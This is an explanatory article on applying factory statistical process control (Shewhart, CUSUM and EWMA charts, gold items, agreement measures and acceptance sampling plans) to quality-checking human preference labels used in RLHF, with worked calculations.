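# Statistical process control for human feedback data

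## How human feedback is collected, and what factory quality control offers

Statistical process control is a set of methods that manufacturers use to keep their output consistent. Its main tool is the control chart, a plot of a quality measure over time with limits that show how much variation a stable process produces. Manufacturers usually combine control charts with acceptance sampling and root-cause analysis. In acceptance sampling, an inspector examines part of a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch by a fixed rule. Root-cause analysis is a systematic search for why a fault arose. Engineers in the American telephone industry developed control charts and acceptance sampling in the 1920s.

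Human feedback data are people's judgments of AI model output, which developers use to train and evaluate those models. A common form is the preference label, which records which of two responses a person judged better and sometimes by how much. The people who produce the labels, called annotators, are paid to work from written instructions, and they make mistakes. This resembles a production line, so factory quality control methods might work here too. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) write in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that the field has paid little attention to the matter, probably because the field moves so fast, and that engineers who receive the labels usually treat them as correct.

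### From two responses to a reward score

Preference labels are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which scores responses. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. For tasks such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, developers now also train on verifiable rewards, which need no human judge. Lambert places RLHF's contribution largely in style and in "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify", so human labels matter most for the qualities on which they are hardest to check.

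In an invented example, a user asks a model in training how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. The model randomly samples two responses. One gives four short steps. The other gives the same steps, explains why hot water harms wool, and is three times as long. The developer sends the pair to an annotator, often through a vendor, a company that recruits, trains and pays annotators. She reads both and picks the longer one. The developer gets back a row with four entries, which Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, describe as the prompt, the two responses and a binary label that is 1 if the first response is better and 0 if the second is. The row doesn't include her reasons or the hour at which she worked unless someone decided to record them.

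Users also supply labels. ChatGPT occasionally shows two responses to the same question and asks which the user prefers. Cai and Li point out that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but that a company cannot plant test questions or make anyone answer twice. Quality control is much easier to apply to hired annotators.

The reward model usually rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the model gives responses *i* and *j* the scores *r<sub>i</sub>* and *r<sub>j</sub>*, the probability that a person prefers *i* is

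$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under this formula. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scored response a 73 per cent chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88 per cent. When an annotator clicks the wrong button, the resulting row looks like any other, but it has a disproportionate effect on training. If the model already scores the better response two points higher, a reversed label moves the scores about seven times as much as a correct one.

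Large developers disclose little about how they manage human feedback. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document their training, lists "N/A" for Google's Gemini models under both the volume of human preference data and whether it was filtered. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contains a similar complaint that technical reports in general often give incomplete reasons for their design choices, or none. Procedures are better documented for datasets that researchers publish.

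### The checks in ordinary use

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the textbook sequence for collecting human feedback. Before any labelling, the developer defines the task, writes guidelines with worked examples, and holds a calibration session in which annotators label the same items and discuss where they differ. The developer checks accuracy during the work and combines several labels per item into one at the end.

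Some projects also test candidate annotators. For *HPSv3* (2025), a model of human preferences between images, 20 professional artists first annotated 600 image pairs. Each candidate then had to match the reference choice on at least 16 of 20 pairs from that set. A candidate who guesses has about a 0.6 per cent chance of passing, but one who matches the artists on 80 per cent of pairs in the long run, exactly the pass mark, has a 37 per cent chance of failing. Any test on a small sample can pass what it should reject and reject what it should pass, and factory statisticians have been calculating how often each mistake happens for a century.

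Annotators take a qualification test only once, and people tire or lose interest afterwards. Developers therefore mix in gold items, which look like any other task but have an agreed answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which presents a large preference dataset, used gold items for 9.4 per cent of the tasks in its training phase. Annotators who failed two or more had to leave, and a queue of work could move on to the main collection only after its annotators had passed at least 85 per cent of the gold items. Over the whole project, more than 350 people were removed for failing multiple quality or performance checks, though the paper says the team mostly tried to improve quality by giving more guidance.

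Good gold items are hard to choose. Liu and colleagues derive two criteria: the right answer should be highly certain, and the format should be similar to that of normal items, because annotators who can spot a test will be careful only on the tests. They used a reward model to pick such items from preference data and tried them on paid participants recruited through Prolific. The items were better at revealing how participants behaved than the usual survey check, a question that tells respondents to tick a particular box.

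Their theory also shows how annotation differs from manufacturing. Inspecting a steel rod does not change it, but an annotator whose bonus depends on inspection chooses how much effort to make in response. In classical testing theory, errors shrink exponentially as the number of inspected items, *n*, grows. When the annotator responds strategically, the improvement slows to a rate of about 1/√(*n* log *n*).

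Gold items need somebody to settle the answer in advance. Overlapping labels do not: several annotators judge the same pair and the developer measures inter-annotator agreement, how often they choose alike. Raw agreement flatters, because two people tossing coins agree half the time. The standard correction is Cohen's kappa, after the psychologist Jacob Cohen. Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 pairs:

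| | B prefers the first response | B prefers the second response |
|---|---|---|
| **A prefers the first response** | 40 | 20 |
| **A prefers the second response** | 10 | 30 |

The two annotators agree on 70 of the 100 pairs. Annotator A chose the first response 60 times and annotator B chose it 50 times, so independent choices at those rates would agree on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50 of the pairs. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. If both annotators had chosen the first response 80 times, chance agreement would have been 0.68, and the same observed agreement of 0.70 would have given a kappa of only 0.06.

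Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that works with more than two annotators. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.701, which it calls substantial, for a preference dataset that a small group of PhD students labelled. The team dropped 15 per cent of the samples because the annotators could not reach a consensus. Dropping disputed pairs raises the agreement on those that remain, regardless of how carefully the annotators worked.

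Another way to check annotators is to give them the same pair twice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares this self-consistency check with checking by experts. The self-consistency check did better over a wide range of sample sizes, especially where opinion on the pairs was close to evenly divided.

### Shewhart's charts and Dodge's samples

Each of these checks produces a number, and an engineer trained in process control would want to plot the numbers in the order they were produced. The reason goes back to Western Electric, which made equipment for the Bell telephone system. Around 1920 the company found that repeatedly adjusting a manufacturing process to correct its errors could make the output more variable, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008).

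Suppose each unit misses the target by an independent random error with variance σ², and after every unit the operator shifts the machine by the size of the last miss, in the opposite direction. The next unit's miss is then its own error minus the previous unit's error, which has variance 2σ², twice what it would be if the operator had left the machine alone. But some misses do point to a real fault, and an operator who never adjusts the machine will leave those faults uncorrected.

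The company gave the problem of telling the two situations apart to Walter Shewhart, a physicist. On 16 May 1924 he sent his supervisor a short memorandum with a sketch of a chart. Histories such as *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?*, from the US standards institute NIST, credit the chart to Bell Telephone Laboratories, but Shewhart was still at Western Electric, and the laboratories became a company only in 1925. Hunter's *The First Control Chart* reproduces the memorandum's text, which discusses how to judge whether variations in the percentage of defective apparatus are significant. An error rate on gold items is the same kind of quantity as that percentage.

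Shewhart drew a line at the average and a limit three standard deviations away on either side. He chose three from experience, because across many industrial processes that distance roughly balanced the cost of searching for nonexistent faults against the cost of missing real ones. His other innovation was to plot the measurements in time order. Statisticians had usually pooled their measurements and summarised them together, which hides a change that happens partway through.

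Control charts did not cover parts that came from outside suppliers. Harold Dodge, a colleague, began drawing up tables of how many items an inspector needed to examine in a large lot. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), which he published with Harry Romig, used probability theory to protect the buyer at the lowest inspection cost. Their work introduced two terms that buyers of labels could use directly. Producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a batch of a specified good quality, and consumer's risk is the chance of accepting one of a specified bad quality. In wartime, the US military applied sampling to bullets, which are used up when tested.

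Dodge advised keeping the method simple. ASQ's *Harold F. Dodge*, a profile by the American quality society, includes his recollection of why the early charts changed. Workers objected at once to computing standard deviations, so the engineers used the range instead, which is the largest value minus the smallest. They also moved from samples of four to samples of five because five is easier to divide by.

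The methods spread through American war production and then, after lectures by the statistician W. Edwards Deming in 1950, through Japanese industry. They are still changing, and in July 2026 a new manual from the German and American car industries introduced a different way to calculate control limits. *Beyond the Statistics* (Schaeffers, 2026) counts this among the largest changes in decades.

### Is it stable, is it good enough, and why did it go wrong?

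Suppose a vendor's annotators get about 20 per cent of gold items wrong every week. A control chart of that error rate would show nothing unusual, because it tests only whether the process is stable. Deciding whether to accept this week's batch calls for acceptance sampling. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* states that the method's purpose is to decide whether a lot is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality. Finding out why a fifth of the answers are wrong requires root-cause analysis. People who run annotation projects tend to use a single accuracy or agreement score for all of these purposes.

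Shewhart's account of variation explains why stability is a separate question. He wrote in *Quality Control Charts* (1926) that no manufacturer can make all units identical, and his reasons included humidity, worn machinery and the psychological and physiological condition of the workers. Variation that is built into a process has common causes, which in annotation might be an ambiguous guideline or too little time per pair. A special cause is a specific, traceable change, such as a new team taking over or a software update that hides the end of long responses. A process is "in control" when its variation has only common causes, even if its results are bad.

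When a chart signals a special cause, ASTM, the standards body, advises looking for it with tools such as flow charts and cause-and-effect diagrams, and then removing it. Reducing common-cause variation requires changing the process itself. Deming argued in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* that calling a worker's attention to a defect is demoralising and costly if the worker is in a state of statistical control, because the fault lies with the system. He added that a worker who has settled into stable bad habits does better in a different job.

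Much annotation practice goes against this advice. For example, under a rule that removes anyone who fails two tests, an attentive annotator who fails 5 per cent of them has a 26 per cent chance of being removed within 20 tests, even if the quality of her work stays the same. If the tests themselves are confusing, the rule will keep removing people without reducing the error rate.

Annotation projects also need to distinguish control limits from specification limits. According to *Control Limits in Control Chart Builder*, from the manual for the statistics package JMP, engineers calculate control limits from the behaviour of the process, while the customer or designer sets specification limits. In an example from NIST's *What is Process Capability?*, the specification allows values from 8 to 20, and the process averages 16 with a standard deviation of 2. Three-sigma limits for single measurements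 would then run from 10 to 22, so a unit measuring 21 would fail the specification without triggering a signal on the chart.

The same thing can happen with labels. Suppose annotators are steady at 80 per cent accuracy and answer 200 gold items a week. The control limits are then about 71.5 and 88.5 per cent. If the developer's contract requires 90 per cent, nearly every week will breach the contract while staying within the control limits.

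### Measuring without a standard

An inspector can check a steel rod against a gauge, and a laboratory can check the gauge against a national standard. There is no such gauge for the two answers about the wine stain. In image classification each picture has a correct label, as Liu and colleagues observe, but a language task usually has no clearly correct answer, and people's preferences differ. That makes it hard to tell whether an annotator is trying.

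One of their models makes the trouble exact. Let *p* be the probability that a fully committed annotator prefers the first response, and let *θ* be the share of the time that a given annotator is committed, with coin-tossing for the rest. The probability that this annotator chooses the first response is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \theta\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

When *p* is one half, *θ* drops out, and a careful annotator's labels are statistically indistinguishable from a coin-tosser's. When *p* is 0.9, eleven items are enough for a test that passes fewer than 5 per cent of coin-tossers and at least 90 per cent of careful annotators. When *p* is 0.6, the same accuracy requires more than 200 items.

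Gold items therefore need highly certain answers, which limits them to work on which people already agree. A rater's perfect record on them is weak evidence of how well that rater judges cases like the wine stain. The agreed answer may also reflect only the opinion of the designers who wrote it, or the scores of the reward model that helped select the item.

Agreement scores have a similar weakness, because annotators can disagree without making mistakes. If the public splits 60 to 40 on a pair, two randomly chosen annotators with firm preferences will agree only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if both chose at random. The *HPSv3* team set no fixed acceptance standard for its annotators' choices, citing the subjectivity of preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some annotators' responses express no preference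 at all.

Some factory methods depend on an answer key more than others. A control chart requires only a measure that can be taken repeatedly, so it would show a shift in how often annotators choose the longer response even if nobody could say which response was better. Acceptance sampling requires more, because someone has to declare particular labels defective. Root-cause analysis requires a recognised fault and a record of how the label came about, and the four-entry row does not contain that record.

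## What theory says about control charts for labels

The control chart with the simplest theory plots the share of gold items (items with known answers) that annotators get wrong. A control chart can also work without an answer key.

### A chart for gold items

Suppose annotators get a gold item wrong with probability *p*, and each point on the chart covers *n* gold items. If the errors are independent, their number follows the binomial distribution, with mean *np* and variance *np*(1 − *p*). The proportion of errors then has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Shewhart's three standard deviations give a centre line at *p* and limits at

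$$p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a normal error rate of 10 per cent and 50 gold items per point, the standard deviation is 4.24 percentage points and the upper limit is 22.7 per cent. Eleven errors come to 22 per cent and twelve to 24 per cent, so the chart signals at twelve. The formula puts the lower limit below zero, so a sudden run of perfect scores would never signal, even if leaked gold answers caused it. At this error rate, a lower limit above zero requires more than 81 gold items per point.

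Engineers judge a chart by its average run length, the mean number of points before it signals. At the normal error rate, a point has a 0.32 per cent chance of containing twelve or more errors, so the chart gives a false signal about once every 310 points on average. The chance of at least one false signal in the first 100 points is still 28 per cent. If the error rate doubles to 20 per cent, each point has a 29 per cent chance of signalling, and the average run length falls to about 3.5 points.

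If 5 per cent of tasks are gold items, each point takes 1,000 tasks, and the chart needs roughly 3,500 tasks to detect the doubling. In that time, annotators would produce about 350 more wrong labels than usual, assuming they err as often on real tasks as on gold items. If the error rate rises only to 15 per cent, each point has a 6 per cent chance of signalling, and detection takes about 16 points, or 16,000 tasks.

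### Adding up small deviations

A Shewhart chart judges each point alone. Five successive points with nine errors each would not trigger it, although nine is nearly twice the normal number. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead. If *D<sub>i</sub>* is the number of errors in point *i*, the total is

$$C_i = \max(0,\; C_{i-1} + D_i - k)$$

The chart signals when *C* reaches a threshold *h*. The reference value *k* lies between the normal error count and the count that the developer wants to detect, so *C* tends to fall back to zero while the error count is normal and to climb after a lasting increase. The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives *k* as the difference between the two counts divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio. The normal count here is 5, and the count to detect is 7.5 errors per point, which is an error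 rate of 15 per cent. *k* is therefore 2.5/ln 1.5 = 6.2, which rounds to 6.

Setting *h* at 10 gives almost the same false-signal rate as the Shewhart chart, which makes for a fair comparison. Treating the running total as a Markov chain gives these average run lengths, in points:

| True error rate | Shewhart chart | CUSUM, *k* = 6, *h* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (normal) | 310 | 315 |
| 15% | 16 | 7.1 |
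| 20% | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The CUSUM detects the rise to 15 per cent in less than half the time the Shewhart chart takes, without extra gold items. It is only slightly faster at 20 per cent, and at 30 per cent the Shewhart chart is faster. The textbook shows the same pattern for a process that averages four defects per sample.

The exponentially weighted moving average chart, or EWMA, plots a smoothed version of the error rate *x<sub>i</sub>*:

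$$z_i = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) z_{i-1}$$

The weight *λ* is a number between 0 and 1, and older points count for less and less. If single points have standard deviation *σ*, the limits settle at

$$p \pm L\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}}$$

The chapter uses *λ* = 0.2 and *L* = 2.938, which would give one false signal in about 465 points if the data were normally distributed. In the gold-item example, those values put the upper EWMA limit at 14.2 per cent. An error rate that stays at 15 per cent is therefore above the EWMA limit but well below the Shewhart limit of 22.7 per cent.

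Suppose seven successive points have 7, 8, 6, 9, 7, 8 and 9 errors. None reaches 12, so the Shewhart chart does not signal. The CUSUM goes 1, 3, 3, 6, 7, 9, 12 and signals at the seventh point. The EWMA rises from 10 per cent to 14.7 per cent and also signals at the seventh.

Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, recommend running a Shewhart chart alongside a CUSUM or EWMA chart. The Shewhart chart is better at finding large changes and isolated bad points, such as a single afternoon when the labelling page failed to load one of the responses. A CUSUM or EWMA chart is better at finding a slow decline in labellers' care. Running both will probably give more false signals than running either alone.

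### Where the normal rate comes from

These calculations treat the normal error rate as known, but a developer has to estimate it from a period when the process was stable. *Chapter 4 Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I*, from the same textbook, advises using at least 25 points. In the example, that means 1,250 gold items, or 25,000 tasks.

Even then the estimate has a standard error of 0.85 percentage points. If the estimate came out at 9.5 per cent when the true rate was 10, the chart would signal at eleven errors instead of twelve, and false signals would come once in 107 points instead of once in 310. If it came out at 10.9 per cent, the chart would signal only at thirteen errors. False signals would then come about once in 1,000 points, but the chart would be slower to detect a real rise in the error rate.

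Gandy and Kvaløy's *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) shows that this kind of error substantially affects a CUSUM even with 1,000 baseline observations. Gandy and Kvaløy resample the baseline data many times to estimate how far off the limits might be, then widen them until the false-signal rate is acceptable with 90 per cent probability. In a textbook example with 100 baseline observations, this raises the EWMA multiplier *L* from 2.94 to 3.38. They found that the wider limits slow detection only slightly.

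The baseline also has to come from a stable process. In one factory example, inspectors examined 50 cardboard juice cans every half hour. Two of the first 30 samples had defect rates above the upper limit, and engineers linked one to an inexperienced temporary operator and the other to a new batch of cardboard. After they adjusted the machine, the defect rate settled at about 11 per cent, and 40 more samples showed no special cause. That rate was still too high, and the chart alone did not show how to reduce it.

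The factory could run the same machine on the same product until it had 25 comparable points, but an annotation project that revises its guidelines every few weeks may never have that many. Self-starting charts begin after only a few observations and update their limits as they go, but Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that the charts rely on assumptions that can be impossible to verify.

### When gold items differ in difficulty

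The binomial formula assumes that errors are independent and that every point has the same expected error rate. Annotation can easily break both assumptions. An ambiguous instruction produces errors in clusters, and one week's gold items may be harder than the next week's. According to Zwetsloot and colleagues, extra sources of variance and correlation over time can cause many misleading signals unless the engineer changes the standard method.

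A little extra variation is enough to cause many more false signals. Suppose the mix of items makes the expected error rate vary from point to point around 10 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points. This is equivalent to a correlation of only 0.02 between errors within a point. If the expected rates follow a beta distribution, the chart gives a false signal about once in 33 points, nearly ten times as often as it would if the expected rate were constant, even though the annotators are just as careful.

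One remedy is to widen the limits to match the variation observed in the process. An individuals chart treats each point's error rate as a single measurement and estimates the spread from the differences between neighbouring points. In the example, the upper limit would rise to about 27.9 per cent, or fourteen errors. The chart would then give a false signal about once in 99 points and take 5.4 points on average to detect a rise to 20 per cent.

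This needs only a long enough run of points and no information about the items. But it works well only if the variation between points comes from common causes. If the error rate swings because a badly briefed team works every second shift, the wider limits will hide a problem the developer could have fixed.

The other remedy is to adjust for difficulty. Hospitals have the same problem, because a surgeon who takes the sickest patients will lose more of them. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend the risk-adjusted CUSUM for monitoring surgery. It adds a score *m<sub>t</sub>* to the running total after every patient. In the annotation version, *p<sub>t</sub>* is the expected probability of an error on gold item *t*, and *R* is the increase in the odds of an error that the developer wants to detect:

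$$m_t = \begin{cases} \ln\dfrac{R}{1-p_t+Rp_t} & \text{if the answer is wrong} \\[2ex] \ln\dfrac{1}{1-p_t+Rp_t} & \text{if the answer is right} \end{cases}$$

With *R* = 2, a wrong answer adds 0.67 to the total on an easy item that 2 per cent of annotators miss, but only 0.36 on a hard item that 40 per cent miss. A right answer subtracts 0.02 on the easy item and 0.34 on the hard one. A series of hard items therefore doesn't push the total up as long as annotators do as well on them as expected.

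The method needs a value of *p<sub>t</sub>* for every item before monitoring starts. If an item's error rate is 10 per cent, estimating it with a standard error of three percentage points takes 100 earlier answers to that item. Hospitals avoid this by using a model to estimate risk from patients' characteristics. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, used 2,218 heart operations to relate a standard risk score to the chance of death. A developer could similarly predict an item's difficulty, perhaps from the subject of the prompt and the length of the responses, but the predictions would have to be accurate.

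Even a correct risk-adjustment model doesn't completely remove the effect of patient mix on false alarms. Wittenberg calculated false-alarm rates for more than 100,000 scenarios with different mixes of patients. In some of them, the change in mix almost doubled the expected number of false alarms, which were more frequent when the average patient was at lower risk. Similarly, a developer who replaced hard gold items with easy ones would have to recalculate the chart's threshold.

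Exam research offers a closer parallel to annotation. *Using Cumulative Sum Control Chart to Detect Aberrant Responses in Educational Assessments* (Wan and Keller, 2023) adds up the differences between a candidate's actual score on each item and the score expected from her ability and the item's difficulty. In its example of a 40-item test, missing an item that the candidate had a 29 per cent chance of getting right lowers the running total by 0.007, while missing one that she had an 80 per cent chance of getting right lowers it by 0.020.

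These differences don't follow a normal distribution, so instead of using textbook limits, Wan and Keller simulated 10,000 candidates 100 times and set the limits at ±0.114. They designed the chart to find candidates who start badly because of nerves or who guess at the end, and annotators may well behave similarly. But an exam board has an answer key for every question and a tested model of difficulty, and in preference data only the gold items come close to that.

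### Whose answers go into a point?

Engineers try to group items that share the same conditions, so that a special cause shows up as a difference between points on the chart rather than as extra variation within a group. For annotation, this means deciding whether each point should cover a team, a shift, a language or a single person.

Suppose a vendor has five equal teams, and one team's error rate doubles from 10 to 20 per cent. The overall rate rises only to 12 per cent. A chart that draws its 50 gold items from all five teams would take about 74 points, or 74,000 tasks, to signal. A chart for the affected team alone would take 3.5 points, or 3,500 of that team's tasks. By then, all five teams together would have completed about 17,500 tasks.

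Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, study a similar problem in prediction models, where a change affects only some kinds of input and each check costs money. Their method spends part of the checking budget on inputs where errors have recently been large and the rest on inputs it has not checked recently, and monitors the results with an EWMA. The method needed fewer checks than the alternatives on synthetic data and UK electricity prices. A developer could distribute gold items in the same way, though the study did not involve annotators.

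Data for a single annotator's chart accumulates slowly. An annotator who judges 100 pairs a day sees five gold items, so she needs ten working days to produce one point on the chart, and detecting a doubled error rate takes about seven weeks. A baseline of 25 points from her own work would take 250 working days, so the developer would have to use the group's error rate as her centre line. The chart would then compare her with her colleagues as well as with her own past work.

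A CUSUM updated after each item at least avoids waiting for a full group of 50. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the weights for a yes-or-no outcome without risk adjustment. To detect a rise in the error rate from 10 to 20 per cent, each wrong answer adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the sum and each right answer subtracts 0.12, so about six right answers cancel one wrong one.

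Small changes remain hard to detect. In one of Steiner and Woodall's simulations, the death rate rose from 10 to 12.5 per cent after the first 100 patients. After another 100 patients, only 12 per cent of the charts were above the limit, or 15 per cent when tuned for exactly that change. An annotator would take a month to label 100 gold items. Gold-item charts look practical for teams and vendors but are mostly too slow for individuals.

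### A thousand charts at once

A large project may still want a chart for every annotator. A Shewhart chart of a normally distributed measure gives a false signal at 0.27 per cent of points, so charting 1,000 annotators would produce an average of about 2.7 false signals per round of plotting. Only about 7 per cent of rounds would have none. Charting five measures per annotator would raise the average to 13.5.

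False signals can easily outnumber real ones. In the gold-item example, suppose 5 of the 1,000 annotators have doubled their error rate. They would produce 1.4 signals per round on average, and the other 995 would produce 3.2, so about two in three signals would be for annotators whose work had not changed. A developer who removed every annotator with a signal would lose good annotators every round, much as they would under the two-failure rule for gold items.

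Raising the threshold from twelve errors to fourteen reduces the false signals to about 0.3 per round, but it also raises the time needed to detect a doubled error rate from 3.5 points to nine. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise ranking the signals so that the most serious problems get attention first. A developer could also respond to a signal by giving that annotator more gold items, which takes little effort and harms nobody if the signal is false. Some false signals will continue either way, because an ordinary control chart always gives one eventually. E-processes, a newer kind of sequential test, limit the chance of ever giving a false signal.

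### Charts without correct answers

Some measures need no gold items and can be calculated from every task or from every pair that two people judge. The 1,000 tasks behind one point on the gold-item chart also include 1,000 choices between a left and a right response. If the software randomises the order, annotators should choose the left response about half the time, and the control limits are 45.3 and 54.7 per cent. A team that starts clicking left without reading will soon cross the upper limit.

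But a signal on such a chart has several possible explanations, and only some of them involve careless annotators:

| Measure | A change in the annotators | A change in something else |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement falls | They stop following the guidelines | The two responses become closer in quality |
| Time per task falls | They rush | The responses become shorter |
| Left response wins more often | They click without reading | The software stops randomising the order |
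| Ties become more common | They avoid difficult decisions | A new guideline encourages ties |

Careful annotators agree 68 per cent of the time on pairs that split the public 80 to 20, but only 52 per cent of the time on pairs that split it 60 to 40. Agreement could fall that much within a day if a developer switches from comparing a good model with a weak one to comparing two versions of the same model. Agreement can also rise for bad reasons, such as annotators copying each other or pasting the pairs into the same chatbot.

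Time per task is also hard to chart because its distribution is strongly skewed, with most tasks taking a minute or two and a few taking very long. If single tasks average 120 seconds with a standard deviation of 100, the lower three-sigma limit is below zero, so no task can be fast enough to trigger the chart. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend setting limits at percentiles of the actual distribution. They also caution against transforming skewed data to look normal. For one common type of skewed data, a widely recommended transformation made it exceptionally hard to detect decreases, which are what a developer worried about rushing is looking for.

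These charts are useful mainly for deciding when to investigate. To tell the possible causes of a change apart, the developer needs a record of changes to the models, guidelines and software. Sending annotators the same fixed set of pairs at intervals also helps. If agreement falls on new pairs but not on the fixed ones, the cause is probably a change in the pairs rather than in the annotators.

Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, apply this reasoning to AI judges, which are models that grade the output of other models. They propose running a risk-adjusted CUSUM on how often clinicians disagree with the judge in audited cases. In one of their examples, a system writes notes of medical appointments, and clinicians might find that more and more notes leave out follow-up instructions while the judge's scores stay the same.

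Abou Mrad and colleagues accept that disagreement may rise because the judge, the note-writing system or the patients have changed. The judge could change, for example, if its developer updated the underlying model. Regrading a fixed set of cases can reveal a change in the judge, but it cannot show whether the judge is still reliable on current patients, so they also propose having clinicians review new cases. When the chart crosses its threshold, the hospital would review the system, the judge, the grading criteria and the mix of cases.

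This is still only a proposal. The paper contains no data from such a chart and calls for tests of whether its requirements are feasible and beneficial. The risk adjustment would need an expected rate of disagreement for each type of case, and clinicians are an inconsistent standard. In one audit that the paper cites, three urologists read the same transcripts under the same guidelines and reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. A chart of clinicians' disagreement with the judge would include that variation, so a change of reviewers could trigger an alarm.

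## Sampling inspection of label batches: calculations and replays on known data

A control chart follows a process over time, but a developer who receives 1,000 labels from a vendor also has to decide whether to use them. One simple rule is to inspect a fixed percentage. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark in which people judge videos, inspects 20 per cent of each batch. If more than 10 per cent of the inspected annotations are wrong, a different annotator relabels the whole batch.

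The protection this rule gives depends heavily on batch size. Suppose 15 per cent of the labels are wrong. In a batch of 100, the inspector checks 20 labels and passes the batch if she finds no more than two errors, which happens 38 per cent of the time. In a batch of 1,000, she checks 200 labels, and the batch passes less than 2 per cent of the time. In acceptance sampling, the developer instead chooses the risks first and then calculates how many labels to inspect.

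### Finding the smallest sample

A single sampling plan consists of two numbers. The inspector checks *n* randomly chosen labels, and the developer accepts the batch if no more than *c* of them are wrong. (An entrance test that requires 16 right answers out of 20 has the same form, with *n* = 20 and *c* = 4.) If a batch of *N* labels contains *D* wrong ones, the probability of accepting it is

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sum_{i=0}^{c} \frac{\binom{D}{i}\binom{N-D}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

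This is the hypergeometric distribution, which applies because the inspector never checks the same label twice. The binomial distribution is simpler but treats every check as a draw from an endless supply of labels, so it is accurate enough only when the batch is at least ten times as large as the sample.

The developer then names two error rates. Batches at the acceptable rate *p<sub>a</sub>* should nearly always pass, and batches at the unacceptable rate *p<sub>r</sub>* should seldom pass. With producer's risk *α* and consumer's risk *β*, the plan has to satisfy two inequalities, where *X* is the number of errors in the sample:

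$$P(X \le c;\; p_a, n) \ge 1-\alpha \qquad\qquad P(X \le c;\; p_r, n) \le \beta$$

A larger sample makes the second inequality easier to satisfy and the first one harder. Grubbs published tables for finding the smallest sample when the batch is large in *On Designing Single Sampling Inspection Plans*. His example was a plan that accepts 95 per cent of good batches and rejects 90 per cent of bad ones. Those are still the standard risks, according to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*.

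A computer can now search for the plan directly. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, describe the procedure. It starts at *c* = 0 and finds the smallest sample that satisfies the second inequality and the largest that satisfies the first. If the smallest is no larger than the largest, the search is over. Otherwise *c* goes up by one. For a batch of 1,000, with *p<sub>a</sub>* = 2 per cent, *p<sub>r</sub>* = 5 per cent, *α* = 5 per cent and *β* = 20 per cent, the search goes like this:

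| Errors allowed, *c* | Smallest *n* that stops enough bad batches | Largest *n* that passes enough good batches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 2 |
| 5 | 153 | 140 |
| 6 | 175 | 178 |

The plan is therefore to inspect 175 labels and accept the batch if no more than six are wrong. Its acceptance probability falls gradually as the true error rate rises:

| True error rate | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
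| 1% | 99.97% |
| 2% | 95.5% |
| 3% | 73.9% |
| 4% | 43.2% |
| 5% | 19.8% |

Quality engineers call this the operating characteristic curve. The range between 2 and 5 per cent is an indifference zone, in which the developer has asked for no particular protection. Narrowing the zone requires a larger sample. In the textbook's example of a batch of 500, distinguishing a 5 per cent error rate from 15 per cent takes a sample of 51, while distinguishing 5 per cent from 8 per cent at the same risks takes 226, nearly half the batch.

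### Stopping early

An inspector who finds ten errors in the first 40 labels has little reason to check another 135. Double sampling therefore splits the inspection into two stages. In the textbook's example, a single-sampling plan for a batch of 1,000 labels requires checking 134 and allows up to three errors. Under the double-sampling plan, the inspector first checks 88 labels, accepting the batch if there is at most one error and rejecting it if there are four or more. If there are two or three errors, the inspector checks another 88 labels and accepts the batch if the two samples together contain no more than four errors.

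The two plans give almost the same protection. Both accept just under 8 per cent of batches with 5 per cent errors, and the double plan accepts slightly more of the batches with 1 per cent errors, 98 per cent against 97. If *P*<sub>2</sub> is the probability of needing the second stage, the average number of labels inspected is

$$n_1 + n_2 P_2$$

That comes to about 106 when 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, 131 at 3 per cent and 113 at 5 per cent. The saving almost disappears at 3 per cent because about half of such batches need the second stage. Double sampling also takes more bookkeeping and is awkward when inspection is slow, for example if each round has to wait for a panel of doctors.

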